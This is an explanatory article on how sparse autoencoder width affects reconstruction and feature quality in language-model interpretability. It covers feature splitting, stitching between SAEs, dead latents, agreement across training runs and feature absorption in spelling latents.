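# How feature quality changes as sparse autoencoders get wider

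## Dictionary width, sparsity and reconstruction

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. It learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each internal state as a weighted sum of a few of them. The SAE's width is the number of directions in its dictionary. Published widths range from a few thousand to tens of millions.

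Wider dictionaries reconstruct the model's activations more accurately, but their entries do not necessarily describe the model better. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the model card for one recent set of SAEs, lists widths up to about 1 million but generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000.

### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, this vector has 768 entries. Most work on sparse autoencoders uses the residual stream, the running vector that each layer takes as input and adds to.

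A feature is a property that the model itself represents, such as a text's language or sentiment. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) cites several lines of evidence that a good part of a model's activations are sums of a few directions, each representing one feature. The number of such directions can far exceed the number of entries in the activation vector, as long as only a few are in use at once. SAEs are meant to recover these directions without labels. An SAE's dictionary entries are called latents, and a latent may or may not match a feature.

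*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the trainer chooses a dictionary's width without knowing how many features the model has. The trainer therefore can't tell in advance whether 16,000 latents are too few or too many. Toy problems with a known limit on the number of features give some idea of what to expect. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained dictionaries on networks with 64 hidden neurons, at widths from half to sixteen times that number. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the count of features levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a weak penalty it kept growing at every width tested. The number of latents an SAE uses therefore depends on how it was trained as well as on what the network contains.

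An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into n numbers, one for each latent, and the decoder turns those numbers back into an approximation of x:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here n is the width. Each latent has a row of E and an entry of b, which together with the function σ determine when it fires, and a column of D, which is the direction it adds when it does. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise a loss of the form

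‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z)

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, S(z) is a penalty for using many latents, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

The common designs differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- **L1.** The function σ is a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and S(z) is the sum of the activations that remain. The penalty drives many latents to zero but also shrinks the ones that stay active.
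- **TopK.** The encoder keeps the k largest entries and zeroes the rest, so the loss needs no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used this design to train SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4.
- **JumpReLU.** Each latent has its own learned threshold, and anything below the threshold becomes zero. S(z) is the number of latents still active.

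L0 is the average number of latents active per token. In a TopK SAE, it equals k. Width and L0 are set separately. An SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 32 uses about 0.05% of its dictionary per token on average. If L0 stays fixed as the dictionary grows, the average latent fires less often, because the same number of activations is spread over more latents.

L0 alone has a strong effect on reconstruction. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), which varied width and k independently, the squared error of SAEs with 12,288 latents fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as k rose from 32 to 128. Researchers usually raise width and k together, so they cannot tell which one caused a change. Comparisons of width therefore need a matched L0.

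### Measuring reconstruction

Researchers usually divide the squared error by the error of always predicting the average activation, so 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 means no better than predicting the average. This measures how close x̂ is to x, but not whether the missing part affects the model's output.

Loss recovered measures the effect on the model. The experimenter runs the model, replaces the activation with its reconstruction, and records how well the model then predicts the next token. If H is the prediction loss of the intact model, H₀ the loss with the activation set to zero and H* the loss with the reconstruction in place, then

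loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.5, zeroing the activation raises it to 12.5, and replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction gives 2.7. The SAE then recovers 98% of the loss increase caused by zeroing.

Even a poor reconstruction can recover a high percentage of the loss, because the baseline sets the residual stream to zero, which makes the model predict text very badly. The 16-million-latent SAE that Gao and colleagues trained recovers 98.2% of the loss, yet GPT-4 with that reconstruction in place predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Small differences near the top of the scale matter because going from 98% to 99% halves the increase in loss that the SAE causes. Lieberum and colleagues avoid the baseline by reporting this increase, H* − H, directly.

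### Why reconstruction improves with width

The best achievable reconstruction cannot get worse as the dictionary grows, because a wider SAE can reproduce any narrower one. An SAE with n + m latents can copy the encoder rows, decoder columns and biases of an SAE with n latents, and give the other m latents encoder weights of zero and a bias low enough that they never fire. The two SAEs then produce the same output on every input, with the same L0 and the same sparsity penalty. A wider SAE can therefore match any loss the narrower one reaches, and the additional latents can usually lower it further.

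The guarantee applies only to the best SAE of each width, which training may not find. Many latents in wide SAEs can die, meaning that they stop firing during training. When Gao and colleagues took no measures against this, they saw up to 90% dead latents and a clearly worse error as a result. In designs with a penalty, the guarantee covers the sum of the error and the penalty, so at the same λ a wider SAE may settle at a lower L0 with a somewhat higher error. Loss recovered is not part of the training objective, but it tends to improve because smaller errors usually do less damage to the model's predictions.

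Widening an SAE does not guarantee that its features stay as good, because the training loss has no term for feature quality. A wide SAE could match a narrow one's feature quality by copying its latents, but training selects for low reconstruction error and few active latents. If replacing a clear, general latent with several odd ones lowers the loss, training will tend to make that replacement.

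Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, an SAE with infinitely many latents, one for every possible direction, of which exactly one may fire on each input. Every activation has a latent that points in the same direction, and firing that latent at the right strength reconstructs the activation perfectly. L0 is 1, the lowest possible value for a nonzero output. But because the dictionary simply contains every direction, it would be the same for any model, and a latent's firing shows nothing about which properties two inputs share.

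The same effect appears gradually in a finite, two-dimensional example. Suppose an SAE's latents are spread evenly around a circle, only one fires at a time, and the inputs point in random directions. With 8 latents, the nearest one is at most 22.5 degrees away, and the squared error is at most about 15% of the input's squared length. With 64 latents, that limit falls about sixty-fold, to 0.2%, even though the data contain no features. Covering a space with hundreds of dimensions this way takes vastly more latents, so no real SAE comes close to the limiting case. Still, when Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random vectors with 768 entries, the error fell as they added latents, though far more slowly than on GPT-2's activations. This difference is evidence that SAEs exploit real structure in a model, but it does not show that every further reduction in error comes from such structure.

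Gao and colleagues also put the point in terms of information. They call it "not a fair comparison" to set the errors of SAEs of different widths side by side, because a larger dictionary is a looser bottleneck. The effect is easy to calculate. An SAE passes on two things about its input: which latents fire, and how strongly. With 32 active latents there are always 32 strengths to pass on, whatever the width. The number of possible sets of 32 latents, however, grows quickly with n. Naming one of them takes log₂ of "n choose 32" bits, if every set is equally likely:

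| Width | Bits needed to name 32 active latents |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 266 |
| 65,536 | 394 |
| 16.8 million | 650 |

Each doubling of the width adds about 32 bits, one for each active latent. At the same L0, the choice of which latents fire can therefore carry nearly 50% more information in the SAE with 65,536 latents than in the one with 4,096. The narrower SAE would need about 51 active latents instead of 32 to have as many possible combinations. Real latents fire unevenly, so these figures are upper limits, but they show that SAEs with the same L0 can differ in how much information they carry. A wider SAE should reconstruct better for this reason alone, whatever its latents mean.

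### The three main sets of SAEs

Most of the evidence on how feature quality changes with width comes from three collections of SAEs. The first is a grid of TopK SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, at layer 8 of 12. They varied the total number of latents (n) and the number active per token (k) independently. Because TopK fixes L0 exactly, the grid separates the effect of width from that of sparsity. Results at the edge of the grid, where k = 512, need careful interpretation because the number of active latents approaches the activation's 768 dimensions, many latents fire on a large share of tokens, and patterns found in the rest of the grid no longer hold.

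Karvonen, Rager and colleagues built the second collection for *SAEBench* (2025) to compare SAE designs. It contains more than 200 SAEs with widths of 4k, 16k and 65k (k means thousand), trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and layer 8 of the much smaller Pythia-160M. The seven designs include L1, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. In a Matryoshka SAE, nested portions of the dictionary must each reconstruct the input. The researchers targeted six values of L0, from 20 to 640, for each combination of model, width and design. Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. This is the most controlled of the three collections, but it covers only three widths over a sixteenfold range.

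Gemma Scope, released by Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, extends to much larger widths, with JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B that range from 16k to 1M latents. At one middle layer of each model, it includes a series of SAEs whose width doubles from 16k up to 524k, with the same λ values at each width. The 1M SAEs are not part of this series because they used a different range of λ. The amount of training also differs between widths. At the other layers with a 1M SAE, the release includes only three widths. SAEs with the same λ can still differ in L0, so a fair comparison between widths has to use scores at the same L0.

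McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) removed part of this difficulty in *Gemma Scope 2*, a successor for the newer Gemma 3 models. They trained residual-stream SAEs at four widths from 16k to 1M, targeting L0 values of 10, 50 and 150 at each width.

The finding that wider SAEs reconstruct better is about as well established as any in this field. In the SAEBench suite, loss recovered generally rose from 4k to 16k to 65k latents in all seven designs, averaged over SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues also evaluated Gemma Scope SAEs from 16k to 1M latents and found a consistent rise in both models. Lieberum and colleagues' curves for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B show that wider SAEs add less loss at a given L0. Longer training of the widest SAEs could account for part of the rise in Gemma Scope, but not for the rise in SAEBench, where the amount of training data was equal.

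### Reading a trend from a few widths

A measure of feature quality may improve steadily with width, worsen steadily, or rise and then fall. The last pattern is the hardest to establish, but it would matter most in practice because it would mean there is a best width.

If width had no effect on a score and the differences between SAEs were pure noise, the scores at three widths would be equally likely to fall in any of six orders. The middle width scores highest in two of those orders, so chance alone would produce a peak one time in three, but a steady rise only one time in six. With four widths, chance would produce a single rise and fall one time in four and a steady rise one time in 24. Loss recovered rises with width in seven designs, which is hard to attribute to noise, even though SAEs trained on the same data are not fully independent tests. A peak needs the same kind of support,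 from several training runs at each width or from many more widths.

If 16k scores best among 4k, 16k and 65k, then even if the peak is real, it could lie almost anywhere between 4k and 65k. A score that rises across every tested width may still fall just beyond the widest SAE trained. It may also level off, at a width that can depend on the training method. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) compared widths from 16k to 524k on Gemma-2-2B and found that existing designs largely stopped improving while their own method kept improving.

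Some reported optimal widths are compromises between measures rather than peaks in any one of them. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of models that outline structures in medical images, compares dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times the size of the activation and recommends 16. The smallest dictionary gave broad latents that were hard to interpret, and the largest had many more dead latents. When widening a dictionary improves one measure and worsens another, the best compromise can fall at an intermediate width, which depends on how much weight the user gives to each measure.

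## What the added latents represent

Only some of the latents added in a wider SAE represent features that the narrower SAE missed, so doubling the number of latents does not double the number of features found. Other added latents are finer versions of latents the narrower SAE already had, or each cover a small part of a feature that varies continuously. Some never fire at all.

### Feature splitting

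In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to more than 131,000 latents on a one-layer language model and found families of related latents across SAEs of different widths. One family responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A narrow SAE had one latent for base64 text. A wider one had three: one for the letters in such strings, one for the digits, and one for strings that encode ASCII text. When several more specific latents replace one in this way, it is known as feature splitting.

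All three base64 latents are interpretable, and the third makes a distinction that most people could not see at a glance, so splitting can reveal something about the model. However, no single latent now represents base64 in general, so detecting the general concept requires finding all three. This lowers scores on tests that allow only one latent.

### Moving latents from wider SAEs to narrower ones

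Splitting alone would make wider SAEs more detailed but not more complete. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the extra width goes to new information by moving latents from one SAE into another, a method they call stitching. They trained eight L1 SAEs with widths from 768 to 98,304 on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using the same sparsity penalty and 300 million training tokens for each. L0 rose from 35 to 44 over the first few widths and then stayed nearly constant.

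"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares each latent's decoder direction in a wider SAE with every decoder direction in a narrower one and records the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The paper then inserts the latents of a 1,536-latent SAE into a 768-latent SAE one at a time, each with its own encoder, and measures the change in squared error. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and those above it tended to raise it. A similar latent raises the error because the narrower SAE already adds that direction, so the reconstruction contains it twice.

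This result set the dividing line at 0.7. Latents below it are novel, and latents above it are similar (the paper calls them reconstruction latents). About 35% of the latents in the wider SAEs were novel. The share was higher in the narrowest pair, at 43% (657 of 1,536 latents). Inserting all 657 into the narrower SAE cut its error by almost 10%, about half of the gap between the two SAEs, but also raised L0.

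One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest counterparts in the narrower SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the narrower SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the wider SAE's is 0.29 higher. Leask and colleagues found the same pattern on average across all 657 novel latents, which is good evidence that the narrower SAE lacks information on those inputs.

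Similar latents have to replace their counterparts in the narrower SAE. The researchers linked every pair of latents with a similarity above the threshold, then replaced the narrower SAE's latents in each linked group with the wider SAE's, all at once. These swaps almost always lowered L0. A swap on its own usually raised the error, but in the full sequence, where all the novel latents were added first, the swaps lowered it on average. By repeatedly adding novel latents and swapping similar ones, the researchers moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288. The novel latents therefore mostly add information the narrower SAE lacked, while the similar ones mostly represent existing information with fewer active latents.

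The shares depend on the threshold. For two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k and 32k latents, insertion started to do harm at a similarity of about 0.4, so a latent with a similarity of 0.5 counts as novel in GPT-2 but similar in Gemma. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, 6% of the latents were still novel, so most of the 35% is an effect of width, at least for L1 SAEs.

### Latents that combine several features

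Leask and colleagues found that some latents in a wide SAE closely resembled several latents in a narrower one, whereas feature splitting suggests that each comes from only one. They explain this with a hypothetical network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can give one to each colour and each shape, so two of them fire on a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can give one to each combination, so only the "blue square" latent fires. This halves L0 without adding any information, and it leaves no latent for blue.

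To test whether real latents combine features in this way, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE rewrites each direction as a sum of about four directions from a dictionary of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for rugby decomposed into sports, Ireland and words starting with R, among others.

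A latent can often be identified from its parts. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resemble the latents of a narrow SAE trained directly on GPT-2. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary SAE of similar width and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction got only slightly worse.

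The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so a large part of a typical latent is not a sum of these pieces. The Einstein latent may well carry information about Einstein that "scientist" and "German" leave out. Still, many latents in a wide SAE are not the simplest units available, and a narrower SAE can be closer to those units while missing other features. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width captures all indivisible features, and recommend trying several widths for each task.

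### Why splitting does not stop

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that under an L1 penalty, splitting generally has no stopping point. It would have one if the model had a fixed list of features and each needed one latent. Suppose two latents at right angles fire on the same input with strengths 3 and 4, for an L1 penalty of 7. A single latent pointing in the direction of their sum would reconstruct the same vector with a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5. Such a replacement lowers the penalty whenever two active latents point in different directions, so an SAE with latents to spare can lower its loss by giving that input its own latent. In the limit, one optimal solution has one latent per data point.

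The limit is narrower for two reasons. Inputs on the same ray from the decoder's bias can share a latent because they differ only in strength, and inputs within a certain distance of the bias, set by the sparsity penalty, need no latent. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four latents were active, one for each arm. Splitting therefore ends early if the data consist of a few separate directions. A language model's activations combine many features, so they have far more directions to split.

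No real SAE gets near this limit. With 500 million training tokens, one latent per token would take about 500 times as many latents as the widest Gemma Scope SAEs have. The argument also assumes an encoder that finds the best possible code for each input, and it applies to L1 penalties rather than to TopK, although the infinitely wide TopK SAE that Gao and colleagues describe has much the same result. At practical widths, a finer division can still lower the loss, whether or not the language model makes that division itself.

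The same theory explains why a general latent tends to disappear when more specific ones are added. If a "labrador" latent fires only when a "dog" latent does, the two cannot both remain in an optimal dictionary unless they point in the same direction. Training can resolve this by splitting the "dog" latent into latents for mutually exclusive kinds of dog, or by absorption, in which the "dog" latent stops firing on labradors. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 and found none that broke this rule on text like the SAE's training data. The absence of a general latent is therefore only weak evidence that the language model has no general representation of dogs.

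### Rare concepts

Novel latents are the best argument for a wider SAE, and which ones appear next depends largely on how often a concept occurs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and looked for latents dedicated to particular concepts, such as individual chemical elements. A wider SAE had latents for elements that a narrower one lacked, and concepts gained their own latents roughly in order of their frequency in the training data. In an SAE with N live latents, a concept that occurred about once every N tokens had about an even chance of having its own latent. By that rule, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to give a concept that appears once in a billion tokens the same chance.

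Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive this order from the training loss. In their simplest case, every feature is either present or absent, and one latent captures it completely. If missing a feature costs 1 and representing it costs λ, then a latent for feature i lowers the average loss by

pᵢ(1 − λ)

where pᵢ is the share of tokens on which the feature occurs. The best SAE with n latents therefore covers the n most common features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), then doubling the width divides the frequency of the rarest covered feature by 2^(1+α), or slightly more than 2 when α is small. That is close to the rule that Templeton and colleagues observed.

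In this simple case, doubling the width doubles the number of features covered, but the new ones matter on fewer and fewer tokens. A test built from common concepts, such as a text's language or sentiment, will show little of this gain.

### Features that vary continuously

The calculation changes when a feature takes a range of values. GPT-2, for instance, represents the days of the week in a cycle. Michaud and colleagues call the curve or surface formed by such a feature's values a feature manifold. When they trained L1 SAEs on points around a circle, each latent fired on one arc, and the loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents grew from a handful to several dozen. The extra latents divided the circle into smaller arcs.

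Tiling harms quality mainly by using latents that could have gone to rarer features. Suppose that the loss on each manifold falls as n^−β when n latents cover it. If β is smaller than α, so that tiling keeps paying off, then the number of features that an SAE finds grows only as

n^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, an SAE ten times as wide finds about 6.8 times as many features, so the number of latents per feature grows with width. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold of this kind and all the others were either present or absent, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

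Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave this way, because it depends on the shapes of a model's features and how common they are. In the toy experiments, tiling stopped and the loss levelled off early when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in position around it. If a model's features vary in strength in the same way, manifolds may take up few latents.

### Dead latents

The widest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had 34 million latents, but only about 12 million were live. A latent that never fires receives no training signal from the reconstruction error, so it usually stays dead. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues set each latent's initial encoder weights equal to its decoder direction, so that it starts out responding to inputs that resemble what it adds to the reconstruction. They also added a second loss term that trains some of the dead latents to reconstruct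 the error left by the live ones, which pushes them towards directions that the SAE does not yet cover.

With both changes, only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead. That left about 15 million live latents, more than the SAE with twice the nominal width had. For questions about coverage, the number of live latents is a better measure of size than nominal width.

At these widths, dead latents also become hard to distinguish from rare ones. Both teams treat a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. But a latent for a concept that occurs at random, on average once in 12 million tokens, has about a 43% chance of not firing in that many tokens. Some latents counted as dead may therefore represent rare concepts, which very wide SAEs are meant to capture.

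### Agreement between training runs

If a latent represents a real feature, an SAE trained from different random starting weights ought to find it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. The researchers paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They called a latent shared if both pairings matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

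Only 42% of the latents were shared between runs. Even across nine seeds, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in no other run. Some of these are easy to interpret. For example, one fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent paired with it in another run is unrelated. Each run therefore misses some interpretable features that another run finds.

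Agreement fell as Paulo and Belrose made the Pythia SAEs wider. It was lower still, at 30%, for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, but that SAE differs in model as well as width. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested this more broadly, using TopK SAEs at three widths on three layers of three models. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The table gives the percentage of stable latents.

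| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9 | 35.6 | 38.7 |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7 | 44.0 | 43.2 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4 | 47.0 | 43.3 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1 | 55.8 | 63.4 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3 | 56.9 | 31.6 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46.1 | 52.7 | 45.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56.3 | 54.8 | 48.2 |
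| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1 | 62.9 | 50.9 |

Agreement tends to fall with width, but not in every model or at every layer. The share falls at both steps in five of the nine rows, including all three for Gemma. Chance alone would produce one or two such rows out of nine. The share rises at both steps in two others. The rise in layer 4 of Pythia differs from the decline that Paulo and Belrose found at a different layer with eight times as much training data. The sudden drop in layer 7 of Pythia is so unlike the other rows that it may come from a problem with those training runs.

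The number of reproducible latents can rise even as their share falls. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the number of stable latents, which also appear in other runs, rises from about 9,200 to 31,600 as the SAE's width quadruples. The number of unstable latents grows even faster.

The average latent in a wider SAE fires on fewer of the training tokens, so it effectively gets less training, which could explain part of the decline. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a close match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. But more training does not remove all of the disagreement. In the main GPT-2 setup that Gerasimov and colleagues used, about 8% of latents still recurred in almost no other run after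 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that fail to recur fire less than half as often as stable ones and contribute much less to reconstruction. Their explanations often mention word fragments, such as "words starting with Div". But these latents are not simply noise, because their directions lie mostly within a region of activation space that is much the same in every run. In a synthetic test, the researchers placed 20 of 100 known features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the latents for the 20 recurred in only about a quarter of runs, even though every run covered nearly the same plane. Two SAEs that tile the same circle could disagree in this way by dividing it at different points.

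An SAE's design can affect the stability of its latents more than its width does. At 16,384 latents and similar L0, Gerasimov and colleagues found 81% of latents stable with an L1 penalty and 52% with TopK, though the L1 SAE reconstructed less accurately. This 29-point gap is larger than the change with width in any of the Gemma rows. The greater stability of L1 SAEs also helps explain why Leask and colleagues, who used them, found 94% of latents similar at equal width.

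The share of novel latents in a stitching experiment therefore also depends on the experiment's design. In the TopK SAEs for GPT-2, about 75% of latents had a match in another run of the same width, so by the 0.7 threshold a quarter would count as novel with no increase in width. Gemma Scope may have the opposite bias. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that all of its SAEs started from the same random seed, which could make them look more alike than independent runs would.

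## How general latents lose cases to specific ones

A general latent can remain in a wider SAE but become less reliable, because absorption shifts some of its cases to more specific latents. The clearest evidence comes from spelling. A language model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, so researchers can label each token's first letter and identify exactly which cases a latent misses.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used this task on Gemma 2 2B. Their prompts listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the new word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The weights of the S probe form a direction in activation space that estimates how the model represents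 "starts with S". The researchers then looked for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe's direction. Usually one latent, or at most a few, stood out.

### A latent for S that misses "short"

In a Gemma Scope SAE with 16k latents at layer 3, latent 6510 fires on "snake", "soggy", "steam" and "soccer", and looks like a detector for words that start with S. It does not fire on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fires instead.

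Latent 1085 also adds the S direction to the reconstruction, roughly as much as latent 6510 does on other words. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, compared with 0.52 for latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly, which makes up for the difference.

Chanin and colleagues tested which latent carried the letter information by setting each active latent to zero in turn and measuring how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. For "short", zeroing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. Latent 1085 could help simply by identifying the word, so they removed the S direction from its contribution and repeated the ablation. Ablating what remained had no significant effect, so the model was relying on the S component of the "short" latent.

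For a latent that detects a letter, precision is the share of the tokens it fires on that start with the letter, and recall is the share of tokens starting with the letter that it fires on. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and is high only if both are. Absorption lowers recall without changing precision, which makes it easy to overlook. Someone reading through the words that activate latent 6510 sees words starting with S and has no reason to notice that "short" is missing.

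Ordinary feature splitting is less of a problem. In a layer 0 SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Each can be described briefly, unlike the exceptions of latent 6510, and a user who finds both has latents for the whole letter.

### Why training favours absorption

Suppose that the features "starts with S" (the parent) and "short" (the child) have perpendicular unit vectors f₁ and f₂ as their directions, and that each has a strength of 1 when present. The word "short" also starts with S, so its activation is f₁ + f₂. Suppose also that all decoder directions have length 1, as in most L1 SAEs.

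If each feature has its own latent, both fire on "short" with a strength of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. Because the two directions are perpendicular, a single latent along their sum reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The parent latent must then not fire on "short", or the reconstruction would contain the S direction, f₁, twice. An encoder direction of f₁ − f₂ does this, giving 1 on other words starting with S and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

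Training can reach this solution in small steps. Let the child latent's decoder point along f₂ + δf₁ and the parent's encoder along f₁ − δf₂, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On "short", the parent latent fires with strength 1 − δ and the child latent with √(1 + δ²), for a penalty of

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

The sparsity penalty falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. Reconstruction stays perfect, so every small increase in absorption lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues give a similar proof, but they don't rescale the merged decoder direction to unit length, which makes the drop look larger, from 2 to 1.

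They also trained SAEs on artificial data to check that this happens in practice. The data had four perpendicular features, and the SAE had four latents, enough for one each. The parent was present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always alongside the parent. The trained SAE merged the two features in the child's latent, and the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present. The parent's latent fired on 20 of every 25 inputs containing the parent, so its recall fell to 80% while its precision stayed perfect. By the calculation above, merging the features lowers their average L1 penalty from 0.30 to 0.27 per input.

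The SAE had a latent available for every feature, so absorption does not come from a shortage of latents. Absorption therefore differs from hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together.

Real features vary in strength, which makes absorption less complete. A merged latent adds the parent and child in a fixed ratio, so when the actual ratio differs, the parent latent has to fire weakly to correct the reconstruction. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, its latent fired at 0.22 on an input where both features had a strength of 1, compared with 1.00 when the parent appeared alone. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, its latent did not fire at all. They call this partial absorption. A user who treats any activation as a detection would find the parent in the first input but miss it in the second, though both contain it.

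Absorption also weakens if the child sometimes occurs alone, because the merged latent then adds a parent feature that is not there. In a toy model where the child occurred alone 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 when both features were present. According to *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post on the same experiments, the amount of absorption in such cases depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty. A stronger penalty favors sparser activations even when they increase the reconstruction error.

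The same incentive exists without an L1 penalty. In a JumpReLU SAE, a merger lowers the penalty by leaving one latent active instead of two. In a TopK SAE, it lets another latent activate, which can reduce the error. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a toy model with BatchTopK, a variant that limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs.

### Why more latents mean more exceptions

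A child feature can absorb its parent only once it has its own latent. If an SAE is too narrow to have a latent for "short", the general S latent is the obvious one to carry the S direction on that word. A wider SAE has latents for more individual words, and each of these can fire in place of the general latent on its word.

Suppose a parent has ten children that each account for 5% of its cases, and the other half of its cases involve no child that ever gets a latent. If every child with a latent absorbs the parent completely, the parent latent's scores are:

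| Children with their own latent | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Four | 100% | 80% | 0.89 |
| All ten | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |

In this example, only the general latent gets worse as the SAE gets wider. The wider SAEs have precise latents for ten more features and reconstruct more of the activation. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* describes the limit of one latent per data point. In that limit, the general latent would have no cases left.

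Frequent concepts tend to get their own latents before rare ones, so the S latent should stop firing on common words first. These words make up a large share of ordinary text, but a spelling test that runs through the vocabulary counts each token once, giving "short" no more weight than a rare surname. Such a test may therefore understate how often the S latent fails on ordinary text.

### Two ways to measure absorption

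A latent can miss a token for many reasons, so a measure of absorption has to show that another latent carried the missing information. The original measure by Chanin and colleagues does this by ablation, in three steps:

1. Choose the main latents for a letter. The best single latent comes first, and another joins it if adding it to a small probe raises the F1 by more than 0.03. This way, a split into uppercase and lowercase latents does not count as absorption.
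2. Find the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. Estimate the effect of zeroing each active latent on those tokens. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The result for each letter is

absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens the probe classifies correctly

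If the probe gets 1,000 tokens right, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 90 of those meet the third condition, the absorption rate is 9%. The other 60 misses have no clear cause.

The cosine threshold is easy to pass. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, so about one random direction in nine would have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The ablation test is much stricter. A typical absorbing latent has an effect above 6, while all the others are well below 0.5, so any threshold from about 0.5 to 3 gives similar results.

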